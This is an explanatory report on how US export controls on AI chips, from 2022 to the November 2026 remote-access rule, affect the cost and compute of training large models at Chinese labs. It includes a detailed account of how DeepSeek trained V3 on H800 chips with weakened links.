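# How restrictions on AI chip supply change the computing that Chinese labs need to train large models

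## Chip restrictions on China and what training a large model takes

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, writes the rules. It has revised them several times, most recently in November 2026, when it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have continued to release large models.

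Whether a chip ban increases the computing needed to train a model, or only makes it harder to get, depends on how computing is measured. Training takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which chips need a certain number of hours to perform, and each hour has a price. A ban can raise the hourly price without changing the number of hours. It can also increase the hours needed to perform the same number of operations.

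### What a training run takes

A large language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the software rewards the successful attempts.

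Developers count this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. For pre-training a simple rule comes close to the true total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each token takes per active parameter. About two come in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass, when the software works out how each parameter should change. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

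That formula doesn't include any property of the chip, so training this model on this text takes the same 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations on any hardware. A ban can change the figure only indirectly, by pushing the lab towards a different model or different data.

Every chip has a peak speed, the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) it could perform if its arithmetic units were never idle. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and the share of it used for operations the model needs is called utilization. At 40% utilization, a plausible figure for a large run, the example run takes about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is almost 290 years on one H100 or 53 days on 2,000. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5 million, not counting the experiments that came before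 it.

Labs use thousands of chips for their combined memory as well as to save time. During training, the software typically keeps around 16 bytes for each parameter, including the inactive ones, so the example model fills nearly 10 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 120 of them to hold the model before any data is loaded.

When a model is spread over many chips, the chips must constantly exchange results, and they sit idle while they wait for each other's results. Slow links therefore lower utilization and raise the number of chip-hours needed for training. Low memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units, also leaves chips waiting. It matters less in pre-training, where the chip uses each number it fetches many times, and more when a model generates text one token at a time, both for users and during reinforcement learning.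 US rules have at various times limited peak speed, links and memory, and each limit led to a different kind of chip for the Chinese market.

### October 2022: speed and links together

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its first rule on AI chip exports to China on public display on 7 October 2022 and published it on 13 October (Kendler, 2022). The chip limits took effect on 21 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more on a measure of peak speed. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

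The score, which later rules call total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches 4,800 if it can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, so utilization does not affect the score.

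The restrictions applied only to chips that met thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link bandwidth. Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Nvidia could avoid the restrictions by lowering either figure, and it chose to slow the links. The A800 kept the A100's full arithmetic speed but had links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 likewise kept the arithmetic speed of the much faster H100 but had slower links, which lowered utilization somewhat, though good engineering could reduce the loss.

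### October 2023: speed alone, and speed per area

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that loophole. It announced a second rule on 17 October 2023, which took effect on 17 November according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that the main change was to replace the test of link speed with a test of performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS kept the existing threshold for processing speed. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips.

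According to Mondaq, the stricter tier covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also told exporters to expect a refusal when the buyer's parent company is in China, even if the chips are going to another country.

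The A800 and H800 now exceeded the limits. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under them, with a TPP of 2,368 against the threshold of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against 3.2. The H20 has roughly 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The new rule no longer limited links between chips and did not limit memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and faster memory than the H100 has. As a result, the H20 is much better suited to running models than to pre-training them.

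| Nvidia chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position under US rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Licence since the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Licence since the 2023 rule |
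| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Tools and memory

A ban on finished chips achieves little if the buyer can make equivalents at home, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip manufacturing from the start. Its 2022 rule covered machines for making advanced chips, down to particular methods of depositing thin layers of metal, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the manufacturing controls alongside the new chip thresholds.

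In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* refined the controls on chips and chipmaking tools again. It added a control list entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in nearly every AI chip. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, which every kind of HBM then in production exceeded. The control mostly affects Chinese chip designers, who had been buying their HBM abroad.

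### The H20 reversals and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, although the published thresholds had not changed. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

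In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more and faster memory. Under the formal change, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, exports may not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. Chips from Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

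Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, quoting the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler.

By this time Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials want companies to depend less on American technology, and to run models on Chinese processors even if they train them on Nvidia's. The first approved deliveries arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In early November *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne,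 2026), a Reuters report, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Hong Kong counts as China under US export law, so an American licence for China covers it, but Beijing can still treat it as outside the mainland.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. She also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. The $2.4 billion seems too low for the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of any known price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips as sales, or other sellers may have brought them in. The estimate may also be too high, since it relies on two unnamed people.

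### November 2026: rented chips

All these rules dealt with where a chip goes, and a Chinese lab could stay within them by renting chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the present administration's official term for AI.)

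The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

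The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. That equals the TPP of about 760 H100 or H200 chips. A lab that rented all 760 could train the example model in four and a half months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 28 times larger, would take more than ten years. A lab could also use many small, unlinked sites, each under the threshold, for small experiments or for serving customers. A large training run needs its chips linked, however, so the sites it used would count together towards the threshold.

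BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

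### What Chinese labs can obtain in December 2026

Chinese labs can buy Nvidia's weaker export-compliant cards on the open market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of one such model, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Several large internet companies have also each received about 10,000 H200s. A cluster of 10,000 H200s would finish the example run in under eleven days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months.

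Anyone who wants more H200s has to turn to intermediaries. AsiaOne, citing one person familiar with the trade, reported that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China at the end of October for over 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the United States does not license for China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. An H200 still performs as many operations per hour as before, so scarcity here has raised only the price of computing.

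Chinese companies rent a large amount of AI computing overseas, and that supply is now uncertain. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected before the new rule that this rented capacity would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If the 30% share and the 2026 projection are both right, Chinese companies would have a little over three million H100-equivalents in all at the end of 2026, though the two sources may not count the same things. The amount they can still rent after February depends on how many licences BIS grants. Tencent and Alibaba have already warned of delays or smaller plans.

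Chinese factories cannot fill the gap quickly. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity. Kok and colleagues report that buyers, including DeepSeek, face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

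## How a chip shortage can change the bill for a model

One formula shows how a shortage can change what a lab pays to develop a model:

development cost = [C ÷ (P × u × 3,600)] × p ÷ s

C is the number of operations (FLOP) needed to reach a given capability at a given date. P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilization, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The part in square brackets is the number of chip-hours in the final training run, the run that produces the released model. Multiplying by p, the price of a chip-hour, gives the cost of that run. Dividing by s, the final run's share of all spending on computing for research and development (R&D), adds the cost of the experiments, failed runs and unreleased models that came before it. Denain and Wu (2026) used the same formula without s in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate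 what the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai spent on the final runs of their models.

The formula leaves out salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost of four well-known models.

The terms are multiplied together, so changes in them multiply too. If utilization falls from 35% to 25% and the price of a chip-hour rises from $2 to $3, the bill grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.5, or 2.1, even though training the model takes the same number of operations.

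### The operations a model needs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the relationship between spending and performance into two steps. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware and its price, and those operations produce performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. In the formula above, the first rate is P × u × 3,600 ÷ p. A chip with the H100's peak speed, at 35% utilization and $2 an hour, delivers about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. A chip ban lowers the first rate, but it affects the second only if the lab changes the model's design, the training data or the training method.

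A chip shortage can raise or lower C, the computing a lab needs to train a model. A lab with few chips can test fewer designs and may settle on a worse one, or it may choose a model small enough for its chips and train it on more text than would be ideal. Both raise C. The same lab may also lower C by working harder on designs that need fewer operations or by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

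Small training runs may also reduce the benefit of better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as many to reach a higher one. If newer algorithms also save more at larger scales, a lab limited to small runs gains less from each of them. But most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion at every size. Their models also had at most 29 million parameters, and Chinese labs' runs are millions of times larger, so the experiments are thin evidence that these labs gain less from new algorithms.

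### Speed and utilization

The US thresholds limit P directly. At equal utilization, a run on H20s takes nearly seven times as many chip-hours as on H100s. A lab can recover part of this loss by training with numbers that have fewer bits, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu used a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit training on the H800, and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for MiniMax's M2 model, which the company trained with 8-bit numbers. At equal utilization, the higher peak reduces chip-hours by about a third.

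Limits on links and memory lower u. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as the usual range for large training runs. Denain and Wu, whose estimate Epoch AI also published, assumed 15–35% for the Chinese labs because of the H800's slower links. A drop from 40% to 25%, the midpoints of the two ranges, means 60% more chip-hours. These are assumptions, though, and a lab with good engineers may do much better.

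Scarcity also makes that engineering more worthwhile. In a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, raising utilization from 25% to 35% saves almost a million chip-hours, worth $1.9 million at $2 an hour and $5.8 million at $6.

### The price of a chip-hour

The price of a chip-hour covers more than the chip. For the largest training runs up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues attributed 44% of the cost of hardware and energy to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the network between servers and 9% to energy.

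In November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with B300s, chips of Nvidia's banned Blackwell generation. That is five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). If only the server price rises, and the buyer keeps the machine as long as an American buyer would, a chip-hour costs between 3.9 and 4.7 times as much, based on the cost shares above. Few labs may be paying this, since a Shenzhen reseller described B300 servers as long out of stock, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

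A shortage of new chips also raises the price of old ones. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000. They may still be a good buy for a lab that can accept slower training. If such a server holds the usual eight chips, it has a third of the peak speed of an H200 server. Its June price was about a tenth of what sellers in China were asking for an H200 server in October, though A100 prices may have risen further by then.

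Rents in China have risen much less since the new rule on overseas data centres. The rent for a B300 there rose nearly 10% from mid-November to the start of December, 方 reported, while the US rent fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The ratio of the Chinese rent to the US rent rose by a little under a fifth. The rule probably contributed to both changes. Asian data centres have been trying to sell their capacity to American customers instead (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). A measure that raises p for Chinese labs may therefore lower it for their American rivals.

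A price rise in China is, by itself, weak evidence that the restrictions raised prices. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reported that H100 rents there rose by 20–30% between October 2025 and spring 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents around the same time and attributed it to soaring demand for AI services worldwide.

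With or without a ban, the bill also depends on whether a lab rents or buys its hardware. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware. Buying, however, requires far more money at the start. They estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, while the cluster cost $800 million to buy. A Chinese lab that loses access to rented chips abroad may therefore have to raise many times the cost of its next run before it can begin.

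### The final run's share

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, so the final run's share of the total, s, is between 25% and 83%. Denain and Wu used later spending figures and estimated lower shares, between about 10% and 23%. If the share is 20%, a lab whose final run costs $5 million spends $25 million on computing in all.

A shortage can move this share in both directions. A lab that must adapt its software to unfamiliar chips spends more before the final run, so s falls and the total rises. A lab that cancels experiments raises s. If the lab in the example halves its $20 million of experiments, the total drops to $15 million and s rises to a third. With fewer experiments, the lab may choose a worse recipe, but C would have to triple to bring the total back to $25 million.

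Labs that are behind can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, but in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Even a lab that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months to use it, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime.

### A slower chip at a lower price

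The table applies the formula to one final run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hourly prices are illustrative.

| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Days on 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 35% | 2.4 million | $2 | $4.8 million | 50 |
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 2.8 million | $2 | $5.6 million | 59 |
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 25% | 3.4 million | $2 | $6.7 million | 70 |
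| 4.95 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 5.6 million | $1 | $5.6 million | 117 |

At 30% utilization, the half-speed chip needs twice the hours at half the hourly price, so the run costs the same. A lab that needs twice as many chips therefore does not necessarily pay more, though slower chips, including Huawei's, may not be that cheap.

A slower chip can use more electricity for the same training run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour, which is under 6% of a $2 hourly rent but 11% of a $1 rent. If the half-speed chip draws as much power, the run uses 7.7 gigawatt-hours instead of 3.9. To finish in the same 59 days, the lab needs 4,000 chips and a data centre with twice the power supply.

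A larger cluster also breaks down more often. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 50,000 chip-hours and sets the whole cluster back an hour, because the chips work in step and must all restart from the last saved state. A cluster of 2,000 chips then loses one hour in 25, or 4% of its time, and a cluster of 4,000 loses 8%.

These costs are modest compared with the effect of short supply. A lab that can get only 2,000 of the slower chips needs 117 days to train its model, and a low hourly price doesn't shorten that time. A run 30 times larger would take almost ten years on the same chips.

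### What people mean by a compute multiple

Executives often describe Chinese labs' position with a single ratio, such as "four times the compute" or "a twentieth of the compute". These ratios can compare quite different things.

Alder and Birch are hypothetical labs in the United States and China. In 2025 Alder trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the next three years, better recipes reduce the operations needed for that capability by a factor of 80 at both labs, or about 4.3-fold a year. That is close to the fourfold yearly fall in cost that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. By 2028 Alder could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Birch, whose recipe is worse, trains one with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Birch's chips have half the peak speed of Alder's, and its whole fleet is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, compared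 with a million for Alder.

| What is compared | Alder | Birch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, equal capability, both in 2028 | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁴ | Birch needs 4× |
| FLOP, equal capability, Alder in 2025 and Birch in 2028 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | Birch needs 1/20 |
| Peak speed per chip, FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 4.95 × 10¹⁴ | Alder has 2× |
| Whole fleet, H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Alder has 10× |

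All four ratios are correct, and two of them describe the same training run. The one-twentieth ratio reflects three years of progress that both labs shared. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, whoever trains the model. Alder could now repeat its old result with an eightieth of the operations. Birch needs four times as many operations as Alder would, and because its chips are also slower, it needs eight times as many chip-hours at equal utilization.

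The size of a lab's chip fleet is a poor guide to how much computing it needs to train one model. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and in 2025 about half of it served users. The ratio between two labs' fleets can therefore change greatly within two years even if neither lab changes how it trains models.

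Cost is another basis for comparison. Amodei defines a twofold "compute multiplier" as reaching the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. By this measure, higher chip rental prices can hide the gain from a better training method. If Birch halves the operations it needs while the shortage doubles its price per chip-hour, its cost stays the same.

Even with the definition settled, small ratios are hard to measure. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction for its best-supported estimates of training compute. If two such estimates have independent errors, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of almost five, so two labs with an estimated ratio of 4 could have used the same amount of compute.

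To find the effect of a ban, one would have to compare Birch with the same lab under free trade, rather than with Alder. Suppose free trade would have given Birch full-speed chips and a recipe that needed three times Alder's operations instead of four. Then the ban raised the number of operations Birch needed by a third and its chip-hours by a factor of 2.7. The rest of its disadvantage would have existed anyway.

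## Training on Nvidia chips weakened for the Chinese market

Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 by weakening different parts of the H100. The H800 has slower links between the chips in a server, and the H20 has far less arithmetic speed. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but not for AI. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, and the H800 has 80. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, were the best that Nvidia could export under the rules of early 2025.

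When the H800 appeared, TechPowerUp (2023) expected its slower links to slow the training of large models. How much either cut reduces performance depends on the chip's workload.

### Which work each cut slows

Pre-training speed depends little on memory bandwidth and mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic, as long as the links between them carry data quickly enough. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, so it is slow at pre-training regardless of the software, while the H800 is slow only if data transfers between chips delay the computation.

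To answer a user, the model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory for every token. If the chip writes several answers at once, it can use each fetched parameter for all of them. With 16-bit parameters, the chip performs about one operation per byte fetched for each answer in progress. An H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and an H800 can perform 295. With fewer than 37 answers in progress, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is about a fifth faster.

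Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work with training, because the model must generate many attempts before the software adjusts its parameters. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, a set that costs about the same, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with long written reasoning, the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, which made the model reread a growing history at each turn, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

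In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separated generation from training. With an H800 renting for $5.28 an hour and an H20 for $1.85, generating a token cost 2.72 times as much on the H800, but training on a token cost 3.12 times as much on the H20. An H800 therefore generated only about 5% more tokens per hour than an H20 but trained on almost nine times as many. The H800's peak speed is only 6.7 times the H20's, so the H20s also used a smaller share of their peak speed in training than the H800s did. Yan and colleagues attribute part of this to the difficulty of spreading one job over many chips.

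A lab that has both H800s and H20s can use each chip for the work it does best. Yan and colleagues used 24 H800s for training and 24 H20s for generation, and got 1.31 to 1.5 times the throughput of 32 H800s, which cost about the same. *StreamRL* (2025) reports 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput per unit of hardware cost, even with the two groups of chips in different data centres. Both tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues ran their own system for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Alibaba's coding product.

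### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

The best-documented large training run on H800s produced DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. Post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours, so nearly all the work depended on how fast the chips could do arithmetic and exchange data.

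V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. The software picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert handles every token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so in every such layer each token's data had to travel to its experts and the results had to travel back. This took about as long as the computation itself, so without countermeasures the chips would have been idle for roughly half the time.

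Labs often split each large multiplication among the chips of one server, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips must then exchange partial results several times per layer, over the links that Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek avoided this method in training and gave different groups of chips different layers and experts. This leaves more data on each chip, so the engineers had to save memory elsewhere. For example, the software recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, which took a little extra arithmetic.

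To reduce traffic between servers, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. The software scores all the experts for that token, picks the four servers whose experts score best, and chooses eight experts from those servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. If the eight experts would otherwise have been on eight different servers, the limit halves the traffic. If experts were chosen at random, a token would need 5.3 servers on average without the limit, so the saving would be about a quarter. However, a token may miss an expert that would have suited it better. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's own engineers say that they tested how the limit affected accuracy, but they give no figure (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

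The bottleneck was the network between servers, which Nvidia had not weakened. Each server had eight 400-gigabit network cards, as H100 servers usually do, which gave each chip 50 gigabytes per second. The weakened links inside a server carried about 160 in practice, so they could deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time the network took to bring it to the server. V3 used only two experts per server for each token on average, so the links had capacity to spare. H100 clusters have the same problem. *Communicate the Change* (2026) cites measurements by the AI search company Perplexity in which expert traffic took about 60% of the time per layer when V3 ran on H100s, and still 32% after engineers had overlapped it with computation.

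DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a piece of the forward pass for one batch with a piece of the backward pass for another, so the chip can compute one while the data for the other is on its way. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, which shortens the idle time when the chain fills and empties. With DualPipe, nearly all the expert traffic, which could otherwise have doubled the training time, happens during computation. However, the chips must hold two copies of the parameters and about a sixteenth more intermediate results. Zhao and colleagues still measured about 2 seconds of idle time in each 20-second training step.

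**Reserving part of the chip for communication.** On the H800, the processor units that do the arithmetic also have to move the data. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 units, or 15%, to move data while the rest computed, which was enough to use the full capacity of the network and the links. Its engineers wrote parts of this software in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and tuned it to disturb the other 112 units as little as possible. They also tried compressing the traffic with a new number format, but dropped it because converting the data could add 50–100% to the communication time.

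DeepSeek performed most of the large multiplications on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. In theory this doubles the chip's speed, and it halves the data sent to the experts, though the results still came back in 16 bits. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can force the software to round all the others coarsely, which reduces accuracy. DeepSeek limited this loss by giving each small group of numbers its own scale.

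The chip itself caused another error because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. In a DeepSeek test with 4,096 products per sum, the result was off by nearly 2%. The software therefore moved the total to more precise units after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept sensitive steps, such as the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

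The larger model in those trials had about 21 billion active parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. If DeepSeek trained both an 8-bit and a 16-bit version from scratch, the two runs took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 8% of what V3's own pre-training needed. The H100 has the same 8-bit units with the same flaw, and any lab that wants more performance from its chips can use 8-bit training, so the technique isn't really a remedy for slow links.

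### The penalty that remains

V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 343 trillion operations per second on each chip. This is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues report 39% or 44%, depending on how they count the attention-layer operations that this estimate omits. All these percentages somewhat overstate how fully the run used the chips, because it also used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

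| Run | Chips | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, by the rule of six | 2,048 H800s | 343 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, as measured by Zhao and colleagues | 2,048 H800s | 385–432 | 39–44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Nvidia's software | 1,024 H100s | 368 | 37% |
| Beam | B300s | about 470 | 21% |
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 558 | 56% |

The most useful comparison comes from Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which reports 8-bit training of the same model on unrestricted H100s. Each H100 reached 368 trillion FLOP/s, no more than DeepSeek had reached on H800s. Zhao and colleagues say their higher figure for the H800s, 432 trillion, follows the convention of Nvidia's software, and by that measure the H800s were 17% faster. However, Nvidia's software has to work for many models, while DeepSeek wrote its own for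 one model and one cluster, and its engineers might have done even better with H100s.

The other two runs show that utilization is a poor measure of how export controls affect training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% utilization for pre-training on B300s, which are among Nvidia's fastest chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s, but its run was about a hundredth the size of V3's, and its model has no experts and so needs far less traffic between chips.

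The H800's slow links probably added few chip-hours for a very skilled team. If DeepSeek could have reached 40% utilization on H100s, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range for large runs, the H800s raised its chip-hours by about 16%. If Nvidia's result is the better guide, the H800s didn't raise its chip-hours at all.

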